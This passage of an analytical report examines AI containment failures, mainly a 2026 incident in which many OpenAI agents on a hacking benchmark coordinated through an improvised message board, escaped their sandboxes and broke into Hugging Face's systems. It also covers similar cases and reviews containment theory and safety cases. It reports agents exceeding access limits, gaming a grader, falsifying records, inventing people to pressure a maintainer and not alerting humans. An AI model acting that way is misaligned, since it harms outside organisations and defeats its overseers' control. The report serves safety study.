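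Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board between July 8 and July 13. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

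The agents got into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, gained full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions in the whole attack, most of which achieved nothing.

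Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its own AI-assisted monitoring and shut out the remaining agents on July 13. Most of the agents had stopped running by then. A large share of them, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on July 12. Wijk and colleagues think an unrelated process probably killed them. If so, the attack lost much of its force by luck.

The known harm was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports no sign of tampering with public models and datasets. The company had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and it reported the attack to the police. Agents also copied a small amount of private test data into a public dataset.

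When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it didn't yet know whose agents were responsible. It compared the attack to the "agentic attacker" scenario that the industry had been forecasting, and assumed that somebody had deliberately directed the agents to attack it. The scenario matched the course of events well but not the cause. Gruetzemacher had warned two months earlier that responders might be unable to tell an accidental case from an adversarial one. Hugging Face's capable security team made that mistake even though it had the full record of the attack.

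The team also found that it couldn't use commercial AI models to read that record. The requests contained real attack commands, so safety filters meant to prevent misuse blocked them, even though Hugging Face was the victim. It used an open-weight model on its own machines instead.

OpenAI took another week to make the connection. After July 13, the agents had turned to OpenAI's own research network, where they eventually gained administrator access to a cluster of machines. An alert on July 19 led staff to this activity. The next day, staff found credentials the agents had collected, and Hugging Face recognised two of them as ones it had already replaced. OpenAI told the public on July 21 and stopped all training and use of the research model on July 25.

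### Signs that nobody put together

The message board existed before the attack. On May 12, an agent in an ordinary training run needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and began to answer them. By May 26, some agents had internet access that OpenAI hadn't given them. The table, drawn from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report, shows what people noticed and what they did.

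| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know what this meant |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
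| July 4–5 | The agents' activity crashed the package service, and responders found an unauthorised administrator | They fixed and later rebuilt the service; tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by AI agents | OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | An alert showed unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems | Staff began stopping the tests and found the connection the next day |

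Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights an alert on June 27, two weeks before the break-in. The alarm worked, and staff had the information but judged that it didn't matter enough. Nothing suggests that they couldn't have stopped the test. On July 5 a different group competently fixed what looked like an ordinary security flaw, but the agents had a new message board within days.

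An analyst using STPA would recognise this. Carlucci and colleagues had identified a late shutdown order as a danger with coding agents, and had noticed that companies' published policies didn't specify who could pause a model. OpenAI's remedies include clearer rules on who can stop or restart a run. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

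OpenAI had stronger monitoring, in which one AI system reads another's written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company later calculated that the current version of this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably a little optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the attack. The alert would also have helped only if the security team had acted, and the people on call in June did not.

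Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinises OpenAI's corporate restructuring, argues that the published details strongly suggest the attack was "foreseeable and avoidable". Another escape was certainly foreseeable by July 7, when the tests resumed. An attack on an outside company was harder to predict from what the responders knew, though the target wasn't entirely new. OpenAI's investigation found that agents in training had used strangers' Hugging Face accounts as early as May.

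### Other escapes

Anthropic had disclosed a smaller case in April. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that an internal copy of its model Mythos gained unauthorised access, and that the company realised this when a researcher, who was having lunch in a park, got an email from the model. (Outsiders' unauthorised use of Mythos that same month was a separate matter.)

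More cases came out after the Hugging Face attack, partly because developers went back and looked for them. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, summarises several. In one, an OpenAI model spent about an hour getting past its sandbox to post its work on a public site, although its instructions allowed it to post only to the company's chat.

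Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs in July and found six in which Claude models reached the open internet. In three incidents, they gained access to three organisations' production systems. The first incident dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but somebody had left a real connection open by mistake. One model published software that ran on fifteen computers belonging to people who had nothing to do with the test. In its reasoning, the model had recognised that this would be an attack if the internet were real, and then concluded that the setting was staged.

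In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported 17 unsanctioned actions during its own cybersecurity tests, 15 of them by an agent running on Claude Mythos 5. The tests allowed internet access, so the agents didn't have to escape from anything. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer recognised the deception and refused. According to Not For Private Gain, Meta's models have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after someone accidentally left them without a sandbox.

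OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens more incidents from before July 20. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that some of them affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and that agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images. OpenAI's assurance that no customer data was affected therefore holds for the Hugging Face attack but not for all the incidents.

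The company tightened its sandboxes in August after a first pause in training. On September 20, an agent working on an information-search task still got past the network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI reported no damage beyond this, but the incident showed that the new controls had a gap. The task was not a hacking exercise, so the incident was harder to blame on the unusual nature of the July tests.

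Kahn reports that OpenAI responded by pausing training of its most advanced models for the second time in less than three months. OpenAI said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further. After the July attack, it had already required monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. In August, fully automatic shutdown for severe problems was still only a goal, so stopping a run could still depend on a person ordering it, which nobody did in June.

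### Motives and abilities

The agents in July were trying to pass a test, whereas the AIs in the classic scenarios escape because they have goals of their own. Bostrom's AI cooperates until it is strong enough to strike, and Agent-4 in *AI 2027* wants a successor that shares its aims.

Many of the agents had tasks that may have no solution. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers anyway, but they had read the published description of the test and expected a grader to reject answers that they got by cheating. Wijk and colleagues found that most agents seemed to be attacking Hugging Face to learn how this grader worked, whereas early reports said they were looking for the answers.

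OpenAI's version of the test didn't have that kind of grader. The agents gained nothing from the attack, because they could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

This is more like the agent that kept going to the coin's old position than like a bid for power. But it fits quite well with one part of Carlsmith's argument, that access and resources help with almost any goal, so a system may seek them without valuing them for their own sake. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. They found that 97 showed an interest in the grader, and 66 also wanted credentials or infrastructure that the group could share. The researchers didn't have time to check the classifications closely, but the agents' messages are consistent with them. Some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting whatever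 might be useful to the others.

Self-preservation fits less well. Scenario writers often assume that a misaligned AI will resist being switched off, because it can't achieve anything afterwards. Several of these agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs, to give the others information about the grader. One hesitated because it had a large budget left, and other agents talked it into going ahead.

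The number of agents mattered at least as much as the ability of any one of them. ASI-PATH requires a superintelligence, and most escape stories involve a single powerful system. Wijk and colleagues think the group did things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done, even over a long run. Gruetzemacher's framework includes a swarm of unsophisticated agents, but that swarm grows by copying itself onto other people's devices. OpenAI's agents didn't need to copy themselves, because the company had started tens of thousands of them at once.

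The separate sandboxes also shared a service, through which the agents made contact and which became the weak point in the network boundary. A risk model that treated each sandbox as an independent barrier would have been badly wrong. OpenAI's technical report reaches much the same conclusion and calls for overlapping controls that don't depend on one another.

### Detection and response

Goertzel expected that an AI less clever than people would give itself away while they could still shut it down. The July agents were conspicuous, as he predicted, and even crashed a server. But he also expected people to use that chance to shut the AI down. Bostrom argued that containment would fail because an AI would hide its intentions, but containment of the July agents failed even though they hid little.

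The agents did try to deceive, but mostly to fool the imagined grader. They falsified small parts of about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined. They rarely reasoned about how to avoid detection by humans, and when they did, the reasoning was weak. This isn't very reassuring, because most of the agents weren't being watched closely enough to need to hide.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase joined in. The researchers found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did. This is discouraging for developers who hope to use AI systems to oversee one another, although nobody had asked these agents to oversee anything.

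Wijk and colleagues had far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They say they can't rule out that the model misled them, which weakens the findings about motives and concealment. OpenAI also set the dates for the investigation and excluded questions about its safeguards. However, the researchers saw about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, much more than outsiders usually get.

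The scenarios matched the human response fairly well. In April and June 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology ran tabletop exercises about a loss-of-control emergency at an AI company. They showed, as RAND's earlier exercises had suggested, that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do. A year later, the people at OpenAI who knew about the message board and the people handling the outage knew different parts of what had happened.

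### A warning, or a badly sealed test?

OpenAI described the July attack in two ways on the same day. Its public summary calls the attack a "warning shot" and says that today's models make loss of control possible, while the technical report calls it "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events".

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, takes the first view. He told Booth that if developers can't contain a model at this level, they should worry about much more powerful ones. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who has audited the safety of nuclear plants, puts more weight on the test environment. She pointed out that sandboxes are notoriously insecure and one connected to a package service isn't truly sealed. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect important systems from the internet.

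Good evidence supports Khlaaf's view. OpenAI reran the tests with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT, and found that attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The Anthropic cases fit Khlaaf's view even better, because Claude had a false description of its surroundings and an internet connection that had accidentally been left on. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved fairly cautiously.

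The word "outlier" is harder to defend. The message board began during routine training, when agents couldn't get ordinary files. An OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while", and another incident followed in September, after the fixes. Impossible tasks aren't rare either. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way.

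The weak sandbox explains how the agents got out, but not why they went on to attack another company. Most software with an unintended internet connection does nothing with it. A fault tree would join the insecure sandbox and the persistent, rule-breaking agents with an AND gate, because the attack needed both, and fixing either would have prevented it. The weak sandbox is therefore a reason to build better ones, but not much of a reason to discount the agents' behaviour.

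The limited harm is also hard to interpret. It partly reflects the agents' goals, which damaging Hugging Face wouldn't have advanced. Some agents also showed restraint. When one asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another objected and the first dropped the idea. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. The outside investigators had no mandate to study whether the agents would have caused more serious harm under other circumstances.

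Like the deleted database, the July attack counts as loss of control under some definitions but not others. It fits the wording of the EU Code because OpenAI couldn't reliably direct its agents. It doesn't meet Bengio and colleagues' 2026 definition because OpenAI could stop them once it decided to. The attack also fell far below the reporting thresholds in California and New York, so OpenAI apparently had no legal duty to disclose it. Those states require large developers to report incidents only if they risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. When thresholds are taken from catastrophe scenarios, the smaller incidents that would help people test those scenarios can go unreported.

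### The warning levels

The Institute for Security and Technology published a scale for judging such events in February 2026, borrowing a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. The scale lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. An observed case of any of these is called an "indication", and the indications determine a warning level.

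| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators observed anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in production, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
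| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, with harm at scale |

On August 6, IST assigned the OpenAI, Anthropic and UK cases to Level 2. In all of them, agents acquired resources without authorisation and moved from test environments into real systems. In every case, developers or testers had switched off some safeguards, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet.

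Level 2 seems low given the scale's wording. IST found three indicators in the UK case alone (acquisition of resources, deception and manipulation), and three in a single case is one of the criteria for Level 4. The scale has no rule on whether a case must meet all of a level's criteria or only one. The meaning of "production" is also unclear, because the models were under test while their targets were live systems. An analyst could defend Level 1 by focusing on the models or Level 3 by focusing on the victims.

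The assessment also came before OpenAI's full report, the dozens of further incidents and the September escape, which make "isolated" a poor description. In August, officials could still tell from the scale that something had changed, even if the exact level was debatable.

### A score tested on staged failures

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, published in November 2026, tried to predict failures from a model's test results, whereas warning levels describe what has already happened. It measures three factors (misaligned motive, harmful capability and evasion of monitoring) with 29 sets of tasks and multiplies the three results into a single score, so halving any one of them halves the score. The 13 models in the study, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 0.06 and 0.17 out of 1.

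The researchers tested whether the score predicted anything by staging 400 cases in contained simulations. The cases covered four kinds of risk: an AI changing itself in forbidden ways, sabotaging rival agents, pursuing a hidden aim, and working with other AI systems to get around restrictions. A case counted as a failure only if the model carried out the harmful act and a second AI missed it when reading the record afterwards.

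Models with higher scores failed more often. The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. Predicting which model would fail in which scenario was harder, with a correlation of 0.57. Within the four kinds of risk, it ranged from 0.51 for self-modification to 0.64 for cooperation between AI systems. Squaring 0.84 and 0.57 gives the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, about 71% and 32%.

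The researchers also used the score to help choose what to fix. They trained one model against its worst motives and told the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect. The failure rate fell from 32% to 22%, with little loss of general ability.

The 0.84 is uncertain because it comes from only 13 models, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. The 400 cases are 20 scenarios with 20 versions of each that differ only in surface details. The researchers also built each scenario from the same traits that the score measures. The result therefore shows that a model's behaviour in short tests carries over to longer ones on the same themes, but not that the score would predict a failure nobody had thought of.

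Another problem with staged tests is that the instructions often push the model towards the harm. In one published example, they tell the agent to keep a forbidden copy of a dangerous program, and the agent fails if it does so, which means the test partly measures obedience. Nobody told the July agents to attack Hugging Face, and most of them knew it was outside their task. A model that refuses a plainly harmful order might still break into a company's servers after two days on a problem it can't solve, and one that obeys the order might not.

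The study's rule for counting failures also fits real incidents badly. On June 27, OpenAI's monitoring worked, but people let the test continue. The rule wouldn't count this as a failure because the monitor caught the agents. A score for a single model also leaves out how many copies a company runs at once, what they share, and whether anyone has switched the monitors on. All three mattered in July, and the company could have changed any of them without changing the model.

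## What would show that containment will hold?

OpenAI's September escape showed that a developer who has closed one gap may still have others. A clean record doesn't prove that containment will hold either, because a sandbox that has never failed may never have held a system capable of getting out. Researchers first looked for better reasons to trust containment in the design of the container, and later in mathematics and physics. Developers have begun to set out their reasons in structured documents called safety cases.

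### Early designs for a box

The philosopher David Chalmers raised the problem of "leakproofing" a superintelligence so that people could study it without letting it affect the world. Yampolskiy (2012), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, treated this as a computer security problem and proposed a protocol for a more secure environment. He suggested only that better confinement might delay the harm from a superintelligence while people benefited from it.

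Yampolskiy suggested, among other things, letting the AI answer only yes-or-no questions so that it couldn't talk anyone into releasing it. This worry came partly from a role-playing experiment in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and other people played its gatekeepers. Some gatekeepers refused to let the "AI" out, but others released it even though they stood to gain money by refusing. Other experimenters later found that some of their gatekeepers gave in too. The experiment shows that one person can sometimes persuade another to release a confined "AI", but not how often a trained operator would give in to a real one.

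In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined a similar restriction, an "oracle" AI that does nothing except answer questions. They found that even an oracle was difficult to control, and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Sotala's confined adviser, whose advice no employee dares to ignore, is an oracle.

Limiting the length of each answer gives less protection if the oracle answers many questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers can form about a million different patterns, so the number of questions needs a limit too, though each extra restriction makes the oracle less useful.

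### What a container has to do

In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy paid more attention to the computer the AI runs on. They imagined an AI that learns to play Super Mario Brothers and whose only goal is a high score. It discovers that exploiting bugs in the game earns more points than running and jumping, and one bug lets it set the score to the largest number the game can store, about 2.1 billion. If the software around the game can record larger numbers, the AI has a reason to break out of the game and into the machine that runs it.

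Babcock and colleagues predicted that an AI under test would probably want to pass, and would want control of its test environment to gain information. The AI they describe has no grudge against people and no plan to take over. This describes OpenAI's agents in July 2026 better than most of the later, more dramatic scenarios do.

They set six requirements for a container:

- It has no channels to the outside that the developers didn't intend, and the AI can't store information from one test for use in the next.
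- The AI can't alter the logs that people use to study it.
- Automatic checks, or tripwires, can shut the AI down, and the AI can't remove them or examine them in detail.
- Developers can repeat a test with the same inputs and get the same result.
- After a test, developers can return the hardware to a clean state.
- Tests that run at the same time can't communicate with one another.

The message board that OpenAI's agents improvised violated the first and last of these. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues knew of no software that met all six, but they thought developers could build a secure container by layering existing tools and adding a few new ones. An AI that broke through one layer would face another, and an alarm would give people time to shut the AI down.

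They also noted that, whatever the container's design, developers need to test an AI to learn whether it is dangerous, and if it is, the test itself may be unsafe. The builders therefore have to decide how strong to make the container before they know how capable the AI is, and the container has to hold even if the AI turns out to be much more capable than anyone expected.

### Isolation and usefulness

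Babcock and colleagues classified containment by how much it burdens developers. Light containment takes little more work than adopting a new software library, and includes measures such as an off switch within easy reach. Medium containment makes the AI noticeably slower or harder to develop. Heavy containment severely limits the AI's usefulness, for example by letting it answer only a few multiple-choice questions. In 2016 they thought light containment was enough for the research at the time and the only kind developers were likely to adopt. They doubted it would be enough for an AI that had shown it could improve itself.

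A strict container may also be less secure than it looks. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, warned that a researcher may disable something important if security gets in the way of the work. Even a physical gap between a computer and the internet depends on people not bridging it for convenience. In OpenAI's July test, the weak point was the service that supplied the agents with software packages.

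Babcock and colleagues wanted containment to hold only until developers had tested and corrected an AI enough that it shared human values and accepted correction, and so didn't need a container. Containment is easier in one respect if the container doesn't have to hold indefinitely, but somebody has to decide when to open it.

### A proof that containment is impossible

Yampolskiy held in 2012 that nobody should ever let an AI out of the box. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, looked for a mathematical basis for this pessimism. They supposed that experts were testing a superintelligence inside a perfect container, and asked whether any procedure could reliably determine if the AI was harmless.

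Their answer relies on the halting problem. Some computer programs finish and others run forever, and Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no general procedure can always tell which. A common proof starts by supposing that such a procedure exists. Someone could then write a new program that takes any program's text and uses the procedure to predict whether that program halts when given its own text. The new program then loops forever if the prediction is "halts" and halts if it is "runs forever". When the new program is given its own text, the prediction is wrong either way, so no such procedure can exist.

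Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would also solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose a test called Harm can always tell whether any program, with any input, would harm people. It has to do this without letting the program affect the outside world, because otherwise the test could cause the harm.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation and then, if T ever finishes, does something that harms people.
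3. HaltHarm harms people if T halts, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. A correct answer also reveals whether T halts.
5. T and I could be anything, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Since nothing can do that, Harm can't exist.

To connect this to AI, they assume that a superintelligence could run any program a general-purpose computer can, that its input could be as complex as the state of the world, and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. They define containment as a strategy that stops the AI from acting when it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would have to perform the impossible test, so they conclude that no general method of containment can exist.

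The proof is correct, but it covers less than the title suggests, and it has almost nothing to do with intelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that, by Rice's theorem, no general test can decide any non-trivial property of what programs do. For example, no general test can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever print "hello", but people can easily check this for many individual programs.

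The usual reply to arguments from the halting problem is that an algorithm can still give the right answer for some programs. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014), which applied the halting problem to machines that make moral decisions, made this point. A developer needs an answer about one system, not a test for every possible program, and can choose a design that makes the answer easier to find.

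Engineers already use formal verification to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that this works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They don't think it can help with superintelligence, because an AI meant to help with epidemics or poverty must be able to accept almost any input and run almost any program. This is a serious objection to verifying the whole AI, but a weaker one to verifying the container, which can be a much simpler program.

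Their busy beaver example supports both sides. A busy beaver is the simple machine of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size, and in 2021 nobody knew whether the best known machine with five internal states, which runs for 47,176,870 steps, was one. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that it was. People solved this case even though the general problem is unsolvable, but it took decades, and the machine was vastly simpler than any modern AI.

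The definition of containment matters even more than the choice of programs. Alfonseca and colleagues require a strategy that blocks every harmful action and allows every harmless one. Without the second requirement, the impossibility result no longer holds, because a strategy that blocks everything is easy to write and lets no harm through. A less extreme strategy could allow only actions that someone has proved safe. Its only mistakes would be unnecessary refusals. The theorem rules out perfect safety with no loss of usefulness, which makes the trade-off that Babcock and colleagues described a mathematical result.

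The theorem also concerns the decision to let an AI act, not the strength of its containment. If a sandbox can block every route by which a program could affect anything outside, nobody has to predict what the program will do. The proof itself relies on such containment, because its second step runs T in isolation and assumes that T can do no harm there.

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that people would have to accept some chance of error, perhaps a very small one. People already accept this with ordinary software, using phone apps without proof that opening one won't start a war. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise argues that people can't *fully* control advanced AI. Both conclusions are strong arguments against any guarantee, but neither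 includes an estimate of the remaining risk, which could be one in ten or one in a billion.

### Limits that intelligence can't remove

Mathematics can also help the defender. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater summarise their 2025 report for RAND. Even a superintelligence has to obey the laws of computation, information and physics, so they propose building security on the limits those laws set. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

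In one example, two people, Alice and Bob, exchange messages while an AI called AIvan tries to read them. Each time they assume AIvan has become more capable, Alice and Bob add a defence. They move their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals, and adopt encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Most encryption depends on a mathematical problem being hard to solve, but a cleverer mathematician might show that it isn't. So when they assume AIvan can invent new physics, they turn to the one-time pad, whose security doesn't depend on a problem being hard.

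A one-time pad combines the message with a random key of the same length. Suppose the message is 427 and the key is 581. Adding each pair of digits and keeping only the last digit of each sum gives 908. AIvan intercepts 908, but the message 111 with the key 897 would also have given 908, and each of the other 998 possible messages has a key that does the same. If the key is truly random and Alice never reuses it, 908 reveals nothing about which message she sent, however intelligent AIvan is.

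Encryption offers a stronger guarantee than a sandbox can, and it works without any knowledge of the attacker's program, so the halting problem doesn't affect it. But it protects only the secrecy of a message, and only while the key stays secret, so a capable attacker would target the people who hold the key.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain and that failed attempts may expose the attacker. They suggest requiring several people to act together, which helps most if an argument that persuades one of them doesn't persuade the others.

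An older argument is that the difficulty of computation will keep AI from becoming very powerful. *Complexity no Bar to AI* rejects this, arguing that an AI can use more resources and that a small advantage in intelligence may bring a large advantage in results. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* makes a narrower claim, that some tasks have a performance limit no intelligence can exceed. In chaotic systems, for example, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a million times more accurately gives only about 20 more days of useful prediction.

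A limit of this kind protects people only if the AI has to overcome it. An AI doesn't need to predict next month's weather to get out of a data centre, for example. RAND's approach therefore depends on finding, for each thing worth protecting, a limit that an attacker can't bypass.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply to the RAND report, points out that RAND's kind of containment protects the things an AI might attack, whereas a sandbox confines the AI at its source. If RAND's safeguards worked, they would also protect against stolen models, open-weight models and people who misuse AI, none of which a developer's sandbox can stop.

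The reply gives three reasons to doubt that the safeguards RAND recommends would work. Human attackers have already beaten several of them. The computer worm Stuxnet, for example, reached machines with no internet connection. RAND's plan also relies on repeated security reviews, which could take years, and AI might improve faster than that. Finally, a society has an enormous number of things to protect, including weapons, water supplies, power plants and cars.

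Stuxnet counts against RAND's practical advice more than against its principle. People carried it across the air gap, so it didn't break any law of physics. But someone who runs a power plant can't rely on a physical limit alone, because every real safeguard also includes people and equipment. Vermeer and Heitzenrater don't promise perfect containment, but they hope to make an attack take longer, require more resources and be easier to notice, which is valuable if somebody then responds.

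### The parts of a safety case

If neither a design nor a theorem can guarantee containment, developers have to argue that the containment is good enough for a particular purpose. A safety case does this with a claim, an argument and evidence. The claim might be that no agent in a certain training run can affect computers outside the sandbox. The argument might be that every route out passes through one of three barriers, and that each barrier is adequate. The evidence would include inspections of the barriers and records of attempts to get past them. A critic can object to a specific step in the safety case, just as they can object to a specific gate in a fault tree.

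An argument from inability is the claim that the AI couldn't cause the harm even if nothing stopped it. This is the simplest argument when a model is weak, but it gets harder to sustain as models improve. Tests of ability also give only a lower bound on what a model can do, and tests of a single agent would have missed much of what OpenAI's agents did together in July.

Someone making an argument from safeguards accepts that the AI may be capable of causing harm but claims that sandboxes, monitors and shutdown procedures would prevent that harm. This is the kind of safety argument that depends on containment. Its main weakness is that the safeguards may fail together.

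An argument from trustworthiness is that the AI wouldn't cause the harm even if it could. Such an argument could eventually make containment unnecessary, as Babcock and colleagues hoped, but it is very hard to support with tests. A model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. It may also mistake the real world for a test, as Claude did when it reached strangers' computers.

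A case for containment can combine evidence that the model lacks the ability to escape, evidence that it is honest, and safeguards. It usually should use all three, but they aren't fully independent. If a model can hide its abilities from testers, both kinds of evidence are unreliable. The safeguards might still hold, provided nobody relied on the tests when choosing them.

Scenarios provide the list of failures that the argument has to rule out. The table lists failures from earlier scenarios and incidents, with an example of what a case would have to show for each.

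| Failure | What the case has to show | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| An agent under test reaches outside computers | The sandbox blocks every route, or the agent wouldn't use one | Escape attempts by the most capable attackers available |
| Agents in separate tests work together | No test can pass information to another | Inspection of every service the tests share |
| A state steals the weights through an insider | No single person can copy them | Mock thefts, and records of who has access |
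| A shutdown order comes too late | Someone will recognise the danger and act before serious harm | Timed drills with ambiguous alerts |

The last failure needs different evidence from the others, because inspecting a shutdown system can show that it works but not that the person on duty will use it.

### What developers have argued so far

In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 models would commit sabotage, meaning misaligned actions that could contribute to a later catastrophe. The report covered specific ways this could happen, including a model copying itself out of the company. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with that conclusion, though not with all the reasoning.

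METR's agreement is useful because it came from outside the company. But a safety case is supposed to persuade through its argument, and if reviewers accept the conclusion partly for other reasons, it is harder to tell which new evidence should change that conclusion. The conclusion also applies only to the models the report covered, as Anthropic was using them at the time, so a more capable successor needs a new case.

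OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the September 2026 escape, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hopes that these documents will eventually amount to full safety cases, but calls this "an aspirational north star". It concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges each time AI becomes more capable. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of model misbehaviour.

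The timing of a safety assessment matters as much as its contents. Developers have usually focused their assessments on models they intend to release. OpenAI's May 2026 framework applied its risk assessments to externally deployed models, and only "in some cases" to internal ones. A requirement that applies before training continues would also cover research models like the one behind most of the July attack.

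By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required one review before staff could use a research model and another before release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company relies mainly on sandboxes during research, and on alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model. After release, it adds protection against misuse by customers.

*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports two of OpenAI's safety measures. Training takes place without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

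The automatic stop is probably more important than the faster shutdown system. In June, OpenAI's staff saw a warning and decided to let the test go on. A faster shutdown wouldn't have changed that decision, because the 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order. An automatic stop removes the decision, but only for the event it can detect, and the agents' message board existed for about two weeks before OpenAI's records show any forbidden internet access.

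### Testing the walls

OpenAI has also gathered evidence by attacking its own containment. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, describes how the company used its strongest models to look for ways out. The models found weaknesses in hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways for supposedly isolated tasks to communicate. OpenAI then resumed training with stronger defences.

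Testing a sandbox by attacking it gives much better evidence than inspecting it, because the attackers resemble the systems that the sandbox has to hold. Finding weaknesses suggests that the test is a good one, since a search that never finds anything may not be thorough. It is less reassuring about the sandbox, because the weaknesses had been there until the test found them.

Containment could still fail after stopping every escape attempt in a test. Suppose that 1,000 independent attempts all fail. If each had a 0.3% chance of success, all 1,000 would still fail about 5% of the time, so the test can't comfortably rule out a 0.3% success rate. At that rate, 1,200 agents, about as many as used the message board in July, would produce between three and four escapes on average if each made one attempt. A developer that runs that many agents needs either far more tests or a different kind of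 argument that containment will hold.

The calculation also assumes that the next model is no better at escaping than the ones tested. That is probably false, since developers train new models to be more capable. If a misaligned model does the testing, it might not report everything it finds.

Outside grades can't replace this kind of evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade but put OpenAI first for risk assessment, because of its broad set of tests and work with outside testers. The index came out in July, the same month as the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's grade may well have been fair as a comparison, since three companies failed the index altogether, but a company can assess risk better than its rivals and still run an important test in an insecure sandbox.

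### Failures missing from the list

A safety case covers only the failures that someone thought to include, so it can make a system look safer than it is. A numerical estimate that leaves out scenarios has the same problem.

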